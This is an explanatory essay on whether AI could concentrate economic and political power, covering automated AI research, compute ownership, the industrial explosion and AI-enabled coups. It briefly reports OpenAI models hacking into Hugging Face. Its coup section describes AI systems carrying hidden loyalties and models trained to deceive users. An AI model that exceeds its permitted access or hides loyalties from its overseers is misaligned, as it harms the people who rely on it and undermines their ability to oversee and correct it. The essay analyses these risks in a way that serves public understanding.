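"Leads" here means that AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. This is one step below the top of the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used, which runs from no AI involvement to work with no human in the loop. Claude had reached this level in 26% of the work and the top level in none of it.

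OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from a share of 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. The increase shows that OpenAI's researchers suddenly found AI worth much more of their computing budget, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research became.

People also find it hard to judge their own productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Outsiders have to take much of the result of METR's own study on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

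Together, the measures show AI doing very well at research tasks that people have chosen and defined. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

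A doubled pace could still greatly affect competition. If one company makes 1.9 years of progress each year while its rival makes one, a three-month lead grows to almost 14 months after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If both speed up equally, the rival can cover the original three-month gap in about seven weeks. OpenAI's figure suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is also using much more AI in its research.

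### Is the loop strong enough to keep itself going?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with a rough calculation. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If one extra point makes a company's research 15% more productive, then in their calculation its algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point to the next model. That point raises research productivity again, so the process can continue without extra researchers or chips.

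They estimate the real gain is smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would have added about 9% to their productivity. One extra point would then add only 0.56 of a point to the next model and about 0.3 to the one after, so the boost would fade. Progress would continue because companies kept buying chips and hiring people.

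The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The 15% figure assumes that they become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates from 2.5 times a year for the largest models to ten times. With everything else in their formula unchanged, these estimates give thresholds from about 18% down to 7%. If the threshold were 7%, the loop would already be strong enough. On the other hand, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising, as it has so far.

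Two of the paper's economists, in a note for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found a 1.9-fold speed-up, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a company can move faster for a while without the speed-up causing further speed-ups.

Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration that had already begun. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes, each using one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Any further improvement to the same process could save at most another 0.01 units.

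Experiments are a likely bottleneck in practice. In 2024 OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on. The Decoder reports that the supply of compute would also set the pace of full self-improvement, the last of three futures that Anthropic describes. This suggests that a rival with more chips might overtake a leader with better ideas.

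People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will grow as companies add more agents and compute, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. If so, E is near 0 and leads should shrink. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is hard to reconcile with this prediction, though a single year may be weak evidence about the long run.

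CSET's *When AI Builds AI* summarises a July 2025 workshop where experts could not agree on how likely a dramatic acceleration was, though the organisers thought it plausible enough to justify preparing for it. In a METR survey the following month, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%. Both figures look low now given METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, although that speed-up was measured differently.

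### Who gets to use the strongest models?

A company that keeps its best model to itself gains a research assistant that its rivals lack. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company. Anthropic then shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, and the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since attackers could have used the same ability, but in doing so it also chose who could defend themselves first.

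Companies can also keep their methods secret. McCandlish says Anthropic blacked out the details of its speed-up in METR's report partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might show others how to go faster. METR had also seen test scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

Public comparisons understate how far ahead a leader might be, because they include only models the public can access. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival matches it four months after the release,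 the company has by then had the model for seven months.

Keeping a model private is expensive, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. A company that sells nothing has to rely on investors to keep funding it, while rivals that sell slightly worse models can use the income to catch up. Secrecy would make most sense for a leader that expected its research to speed up greatly within months, or for one whose costs were covered by a government.

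Leaders also sometimes choose to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models online.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Full automation could also widen the gap between countries. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that it would let an economy use its output to build more workers. More workers would produce more output, so growth could keep getting faster, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such a large acceleration.

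His formula is Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The United States now produces about eight times as much as Britain. If both grew at the same steady rate, the ratio would stay at 8 to 1. If they instead followed his formula, with k set so that American output would become infinite after ten years, the ratio would be 15 to 1 after five years and 71 to 1 after nine. Britain would have grown by only 13% in those nine years.

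The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade with one another and form an economy three times its size. If that larger bloc were ten years from infinite output, then under the same formula the American share of the world economy would fall below 5% after nine years. A group that started with 60% would instead have 86% after nine years and 98% about eleven months later. A share above half matters so much in Davidson's argument because a country or bloc that has it can refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world.

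Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%, close to Davidson's figure of about 70%. China might also pass one half if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial expansion. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

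But no country makes everything it needs. Without foreign suppliers, America would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, their shares of world output would stay the same. He adds that the leader could separate gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that preserved its advantage. At such high growth rates, he thinks, a country might accept a brief loss in exchange for permanent dominance.

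He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to think, and this announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign companies can also train models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart any robot they can buy.

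American companies would have strong reasons to help other countries, because AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German factory owners might keep most of the gain, and Germany would have robots that could be used to build more robots.

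The United States could prevent this only by blocking sales that made its own companies richer, including sales to friendly democracies. Davidson therefore concludes that it could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might attempt this by using obedient AI to control the whole economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies might extend their existing limits on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind.

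Members of a winning bloc might hesitate to leave others behind, because the same could later happen to them. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A lead might also become permanent if the leader claims resources that nobody owns yet, such as energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim a similar share of the energy available in space, leaving little for followers that later matched its technology. All of this leaves out war and nuclear deterrence, which might protect a country however small its economy became.

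Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that others own. To do that in nine months, its machines would have to double in number every month. Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year at first, and at that pace rivals would have nine years to respond.

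### Would followers have time to copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Davidson in an online discussion of the essay. He argued that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because no human employees would know the important secrets.

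Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too. Designing something should be easier with a working example than from nothing, so he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying.

Davidson assumed that followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's or could buy access to it, while Kokotajlo assumed that they would have neither for at least several months. Kokotajlo expected the leader to sell only its second-best systems. At 100 times the normal pace of progress, a six-month lead amounts to 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson accepted that a gap this large could make copying too slow for followers to catch up.

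Davidson expected the gap to close. Once software improvements ran out, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's, while the much slower work of building factories would still have years to go. Kokotajlo thought that software improvement and factory building would overlap, and that the leader might own more than half of the useful machines before anyone caught up. Davidson agreed that the leader would win in that case, but doubted that machines could multiply so quickly.

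Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about suppliers such as ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Davidson thought these suppliers could demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that a leader with superhuman AI could steal their data, buy them, or pay their own suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought building a replacement would still take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output. He accepted that ASML and TSMC would lose this bargaining power if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years.

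Davidson moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. After a question from another commenter, he decided he should have started counting from the point when software progress ran out, because the company would by then have better AI and more experience with robots. He now considers a takeover by one company more plausible than he did before, but would still bet against it.

Current evidence supports Davidson on one point and leaves the other open. Followers today are months behind and can buy access to most of the leading models, and METR's 1.9-fold speed-up is far below 100-fold. At twice the normal pace, a six-month lead is worth only a year of ordinary progress. We don't know how quickly automated factories could multiply, because nobody has built one that runs without people.

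### What would happen to poorer countries?

If all countries grew at the same rate, those that start far behind would stay far behind. Poorer countries have been catching up partly because their cheap labour attracts investors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that AI that replaces workers could remove that advantage and undo much of the progress.

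Suppose a clothing company pays workers $15 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. It saves $13 an hour by moving its factory to the poor country. If a machine could do the same work anywhere for $1 an hour, the company would no longer save anything by looking for low wages, and might prefer to be near its customers. People in the poor country would lose their jobs or have to accept $1 an hour. The country would also lose the skills and tax revenue that countries that industrialised earlier gained from such factories.

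Until now, new equipment has been especially valuable where workers had little of it. Under full automation, a machine would produce about as much in a poor country as in a rich one, so the poor country's capital would at best grow at the same rate as the rich country's, and it would not catch up. It would also have less money to buy machines with. Korinek and Stiglitz also worry that a few companies in rich countries will collect most of the profits from AI itself.

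Cheap AI would also benefit poorer countries. A village without a doctor has more to gain from a good AI medical assistant than a city full of hospitals. Countries with minerals or strong sunlight could earn money from them, and governments can tax machines within their borders, whoever owns them. These gains could make people in poorer countries much better off without closing the income gap with richer countries.

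So far, people in rich countries use AI far more than people in poorer ones. Anthropic compared countries' use of Claude with their working-age populations in 2025. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. On average, a working-age Singaporean used Claude about 23 times as much as a working-age Nigerian. The figures leave out other companies' products, including free models that may be more popular in poorer countries.

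### Does it matter more to invent AI or to use it?

In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the period when industrialised countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The paper suggests that AI could cause another such split, and cites America's lead in investment and in the strongest models as a reason to expect the country to come out ahead.

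In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance between countries only after businesses throughout the economy have adopted them, which takes decades. In his account, the country that spreads the technology most widely pulls ahead, wherever the first breakthroughs happened. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, for example, but the United States overtook its rivals by using machine tools in one industry after another, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

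The two views lead to different policies. If being first matters most, a government should protect its leading companies and limit chip exports. If Ding is right, it should train people to use AI and help small firms adopt it. In that case, a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead, because a lead of a few months would matter little when adoption takes 30 years.

Recent evidence supports Ding on the pace of adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress could speed up in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, well before it does in the rest of the economy.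 A company could then have far better AI than anyone else and still be waiting for hospitals and builders to use it.

Ding's history is a weaker guide to AI that could do the adopting itself. Factories took decades to switch to electricity partly because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new ways of working. An AI system that could redesign and run a factory would need far fewer trained engineers, and its owner could build new factories without waiting for existing firms to change.

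## Does the need to build physical infrastructure limit concentration?

A company can copy a better model onto all its computers within hours, but it has to wait for new buildings, chips and electricity. People who expect wealth and power to stay spread out often point to this difference. The wait gives rivals time to catch up with the leading company, and its suppliers can charge it a high price. Data centres are also large, visible and fixed in place, so governments can tax them and local people can refuse to have them.

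### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose a leader's computing capacity doubles every D months, and a follower builds at the same pace but started L months later. The follower then has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's capacity. If the delay is 12 months, the result depends on the doubling time:

| Capacity doubles every | Follower's capacity as a share of the leader's | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
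| 36 months | 79% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 12 months | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 6% | 16 to 1 |

Slow construction therefore helps followers only if it doesn't delay them more than it delays the leader. If a shortage of electrical equipment tripled both the doubling time and the delay, from 12 months to 36, the leader would still be ahead by 2 to 1. A ban on new data centres that left existing ones running would protect whoever had already built them.

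Spending is a rough guide to how fast computing capacity is growing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. If spending keeps doubling every year, capacity will eventually double every year too, or grow faster if each dollar buys more computing. A follower 12 months behind would then have at most half the leader's capacity.

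AI capital spending can't keep doubling for long in an economy of today's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts it at close to $1 trillion a year. Five more doublings would bring it to $32 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, capacity will take longer to double, and a 12-month head start will be worth less.

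However, a leading developer can add compute faster than the industry builds it, because it can take compute from other users. The top developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Suppose a developer starts with 5% of the total and quadruples its capacity every year, while the total only doubles. Its share would double each year and reach 80% after four years. The pace of construction would start to limit its growth only around that point. Until then, a shortage of data centres would mostly hurt the customers it outbid.

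### Who owns the world's AI compute?

The need to build physical infrastructure did not stop ownership of AI compute from becoming more concentrated in 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

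The exact shares are uncertain because the data omit some owners. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI showed a similar rise in the five's share, from about 60% to about two-thirds.

None of the five is close to owning a majority of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has the most, with about 25% of what has been sold since 2022. It uses some to train its Gemini models and run its other services, and rents some to customers, including rivals.

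OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on hyperscalers for computing power, and the hyperscalers could refuse to supply a developer whose actions they disapproved of. That check would weaken if developers bought their own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that both companies are reportedly interested in doing so, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

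Few newcomers could afford to build on this scale. The five firms in Wachter and Wachter's figures spent an average of $76 billion each in 2025. Private investment in AI in all of Britain was $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). The two figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, but the first is about 17 times the second, so even a rough comparison shows a large gap.

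Renting computing power is cheaper at first than building it, and it is how OpenAI and Anthropic entered the market. A large state can also pay for its own infrastructure. China's private AI investment in 2024 was $9.3 billion, compared with $109 billion in the United States, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. That spending makes American companies less likely to own everything, but adding one powerful government to a short list of companies does not spread power very widely.

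The owners could also lose a great deal of money. Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. They use the spending to estimate how large a productivity boom the firms must think possible, though the firms may be wrong.

In Albrecht's example of fast-ageing machines, investors require a return of 33% a year before depreciation. At that rate, $760 billion of new equipment has to earn about $250 billion a year. The true requirement is lower, because buildings last longer than chips. But Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, before any costs, was only about $46 billion.

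If the profits don't appear, shareholders will lose money and customers will get cheap computing. Similarly, many telecoms companies failed after laying too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and internet companies later used the cable at low prices. Chips lose their value much faster than cable, so an AI crash would mainly leave behind buildings and power connections. The companies with enough cash to buy them might be the same ones that are ahead now.

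### How much of the income goes to suppliers?

Whoever sells the scarcest part of a data centre can charge far more than it costs to make. If a finished site would earn $5 million a day and a missing transformer would delay its opening by 100 days, the owner would gain by paying any premium below $500 million for prompt delivery. Prices seldom go that high because other builders and suppliers make their own offers, and high profits encourage suppliers to expand. Land with a good power connection is harder to add, so its owners might charge high prices for longer.

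Nvidia has benefited most so far. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, an August 2026 report from Epoch AI, finds that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. That is about $90 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. The accounting is complicated because Nvidia designs its chips but pays others to manufacture them.

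Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about $4 billion at an annual rate. The comparison is rough because the income missing from the statistics also pays Nvidia's staff, but it suggests that the main chip supplier has gained far more than one of the leading developers. Epoch AI expects that the error in the growth figures could reach 2 percentage points by 2028.

Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Customers that large can afford to design their own chips, and Google already gets about three-quarters of its compute from its own. If the others did the same, much of Nvidia's income would move to the hyperscalers.

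Countries that control a scarce input can also bargain with it. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that China needs Nvidia's advanced chips, while Nvidia relies on China for critical minerals, and both governments have used export restrictions as leverage. Smaller countries may be able to do the same with another essential input. So the country with the best models may have to share the gains with countries that have no frontier models.

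However, whether the money goes to Nvidia's shareholders or OpenAI's makes little difference to inequality between owners and workers, and the shareholders are often the same people. But some of the money goes to workers, such as electricians, builders and engineers. A shortage of skilled workers raises their wages, and the effect could last for years if construction keeps expanding.

Those gains may not last in any one town. Building a data centre takes a large crew, but running it takes few people relative to its cost. Once construction ends, most of what the town receives may come from taxes.

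### Can governments and neighbours say no?

Suppose a company plans a data centre with $6 billion of chips and $4 billion of buildings, cooling systems and power connections. Before construction starts, the company can avoid a $1 billion tax by choosing another state. Once the data centre is built, it can move the chips but not the rest, so it would probably pay the tax rather than abandon $4 billion of property.

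Companies know this, so they ask for long-term tax promises before they build. A government that breaks such a promise may get no more data centres. Chips age quickly, so every few years the company has to decide whether to refill the building with new ones, which gives both sides a reason to keep bargaining.

Local people can stop a project before it begins. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some American state governments, under both parties, have pushed back against new data centres because of worries about the cost of living, jobs and the environment. In July 2026 demonstrators in Imperial, California, joined a nationwide protest against data centres. American companies have also increasingly looked for sites overseas. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in a very large site under construction in Abu Dhabi.

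A refusal in one place may therefore only move the site elsewhere, perhaps to a country where the public has less say. The need for electricity limits where it can go. The same article reports a forecast that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030, with the United States and China accounting for 80% of the growth. China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

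Large fixed sites are a better check on companies than on governments. A company can't easily hide a huge data centre or move it out of reach of the law, but for the same reason a government can easily seize it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries might have an advantage in industrial growth, which could let them win the race to build factories even if they lose the race to build AGI. This is plausible partly because a government that can ignore protests can build more quickly. The local veto that restrains companies in a democracy might therefore help a dictatorship overtake it.

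### What if machines did the building?

So far, people have done most of the work of building AI's infrastructure. That could change in an industrial explosion, a hypothesised period of rapid growth in physical production in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Construction might then no longer be slow enough to give followers much time to catch up.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways AI could help improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and helping to manufacture more chips. A company can install new software almost at once, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. One company might manage the software work alone, but designing and making chips involves factories, machine makers and mines in several countries, so a leading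 company would have to share the gains with their owners or take them over.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar extend this reasoning to the whole physical economy and describe three stages.

Under **AI-directed human labour**, people still do the physical work, but AI systems tell them how. An office worker who had never held a wiring tool could follow spoken instructions while a camera showed the AI what she was doing. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They base this estimate partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. David Manheim objects that if a few workers are many times better than the rest, Davidson and Hadshar may have greatly underestimated the gain.

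**Fully automated physical labour.** Robots replace human workers, and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of machines could double about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as that technology improves.

**Nanotechnology** would use tiny machines that control the position of individual atoms to assemble products, including more machines like themselves. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because some living things reproduce that fast. A reader of the essay asks why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, since engineers might do better. But the comparison may be too optimistic, because insects don't have to make computer chips and they eat food that other organisms have already produced.

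The value of a head start differs greatly between these stages. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for a follower three months behind, assuming that the first stage takes five years and that the doubling time in the third stage is one week.

| Stage | Estimated growth | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | Tenfold in a few years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Fully automated physical labour | Doubling about once a year | 1.2 to 1 |
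| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | About 8,000 to 1 |

The leader would probably run short of energy or materials long before it was 8,000 times ahead. During the first two stages, a three-month lead in construction matters very little by itself. A much longer lead, or a large advantage in money, could still matter.

Manual workers might do very well in the first stage, because each would produce much more and every new factory would need them. But AI instructions would let former office workers compete for their jobs, which would hold wages down. In the second stage, employers would no longer need either group.

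### Could a robot economy really double in a year?

Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, reaches a similar estimate by another method in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses input-output tables, in which governments record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables show, for instance, how much steel and electricity it takes to make machinery, and how much machinery it takes to make steel. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that the economy concentrates on the industries needed to build more machines. He finds that this economy could double in size in about a year, even with no other improvement in technology.

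A simplified example shows why construction delays needn't prevent this. Suppose a stock of machines produces new machines equal to its own value every year. If the new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles about every 8 months. If each takes a year to build and install, the stock doubles about every 15 months, and with a three-year delay it doubles about every two years. In each case the stock grows exponentially at a rate g that solves g = e^(−gT), where T is the delay in years.

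Scarce materials could be a more serious obstacle. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that extracting the world's current output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. The commenter admits that manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. Binder argues that shortages of raw materials are not a hard barrier. He could be right about most materials but wrong about the timing if engineers needed several years to find a substitute for one essential metal.

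Regulation could also slow growth, but in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that his estimate of roughly annual doubling would hold even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for countries to keep growth low. Physical output matters for military power, so a country that held back would have to worry about countries that didn't. An agreement among the main powers might reduce that pressure if each could check that the others were complying.

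Most economists expect a much smaller effect. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He and Binder are largely answering different questions. Binder's calculation assumes an economy in which machines already do everything, and gives no reason to expect one soon. Acemoglu used existing evidence on which tasks AI affects and how much time it saves, so his estimate is of little use for predicting how fast such an economy would grow.

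### Can machines reproduce themselves yet?

Trammell and Korinek (2023) find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share. Telling whether the economy is moving in that direction requires looking beyond the factory that makes the final product.

Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $50 for parts and $5 in wages, and the remaining $45 goes to the owners of its machines and buildings. On its own, the factory looks almost fully automated, because capital receives 90% of the $50 of value it adds. But suppose that $35 of the $50 spent on parts goes to the parts maker's workers and $15 to its owners. Capital then receives $60 of the $100 and labour $40, and no more robots can be made without the parts maker's workers.

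Economists call this 60% the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. At 100%, machines could make more of the same product without any paid human work. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from a Stanford Digital Economy Lab team that includes Trammell, follows this share in American data. As of July 2026, the share was flat or slightly falling in electronics. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century.

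So capital was no closer to reproducing itself, despite the boom in data centres. A country can buy a huge number of machines while people still do much of the work of making them.

The measure can mislead because it records who gets paid rather than who does the work. If a chip maker used its market power to double its prices, capital's share would rise even though no worker had been replaced. The measure could also miss a real change, since the figures for electronics may be too low if the national statistics leave out much of Nvidia's income. And a laboratory could build the first robot factory that ran without people long before it affected the industry average.

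The other indicators are mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve and compares their recent values with simulations based on data up to 2019. It finds strong evidence of an economic transformation in two, mild evidence in four, and no evidence for or against one in six. The two with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were already rising before the current AI boom, and the test is designed to count the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Growth in output and productivity still looks normal.

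### Does building prevent concentration or delay it?

Construction is currently too slow for a company with a few months' lead in software to turn it into an overwhelming physical lead. The slow pace does much less to spread ownership, because the few companies that can afford to build can do so at the same time, while everyone else has to rent from them. Chip makers, landowners and skilled workers benefit as well as the developers' shareholders. Of these groups, only the skilled workers can benefit without owning property, and only while machines can't replace them.

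The effect on political power depends on who controls the sites. If courts and elected governments can enforce taxes and conditions on them, a company will find it hard to escape those limits by building more. If a government wants unchecked power, it could easily take over a small number of enormous data centres within its borders. Construction takes time, which the public can use to make rules for both cases, but companies and governments can use the same time to entrench themselves.

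## How could a small group use AI to take political power?

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and his deputy refused too. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later.

Rulers and plotters have always needed other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, and a president who wants to jail opponents needs police and prosecutors. Both also need workers to keep doing their jobs. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist.

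Secrecy also becomes harder as a plot grows. If each participant has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, it has a 13% chance of staying secret with 100 people and an 82% chance with ten.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI systems replace the human supporters a coup would otherwise need. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. AI was far from that when they wrote in April 2025, but its hacking ability has grown quickly since.

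### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff, but a developer can train an AI system to obey a particular person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law, but never decide which the robots should follow when the two conflict. In a company, managers might reject ethical limits on an AI system that does engineering work because the limits would slow it down.

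Soldiers given an illegal order each decide whether to obey it, while copies of one AI model will probably all respond alike. If the model obeys, a leader attempting a coup would face no dissent within his automated army, but if its developers have trained it well to refuse, none of that army would take part. Automation could therefore make coups harder than they are now, depending on how developers train the model and who can change it later.

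AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create such systems, especially once AI does most of the development work and few employees would notice. The systems could then build the same loyalty into the models they help develop, including models that a government later buys.

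Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. A flexible, lasting loyalty would be much harder to create than a hidden response to a few chosen inputs. Auditors' chances of finding such a loyalty depend on how much of the model and its training data they can examine, and on whether their own AI tools are nearly as good as the developer's.

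The last risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so a million copies working at human speed and skill would do the work of almost five million people. If only a few executives or officials could use the copies, they would have far more help with planning, persuasion and hacking than anyone trying to stop them. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to create and harder for others to detect.

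### Military coups, elected leaders and private forces

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with very few people. Forethought cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and a 1981 coup in Ghana by ten soldiers. Small forces can win if the rest of the army doesn't resist, often because officers believe the coup has already succeeded. A plotter might therefore need to control only part of an automated army. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled that adviser could use it to tell them that resistance was pointless.

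Elected leaders can also take power gradually, without robot soldiers, by weakening the courts, the legislature and the press. This is called democratic backsliding. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Suppose a million people break a minor reporting rule every year, and prosecutors have time for 1,000 cases. With AI, prosecutors could prepare all one million cases and pursue only those against the president's opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own. A leader could also replace officials who might object, including those who run elections.

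A private actor might instead build its own armed force. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the factories to make weapons. This is the least plausible of the three routes for now, because a government could see the factories being built and seize them.

Democratic backsliding is the most plausible route because it needs the least new technology and is already common. In the United States, for example, Congress has recently become less able to constrain the president.

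### Would the public see it happening?

People can resist only what they notice and understand. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes four ways AI could make both harder, and says this part of the problem is the least studied.

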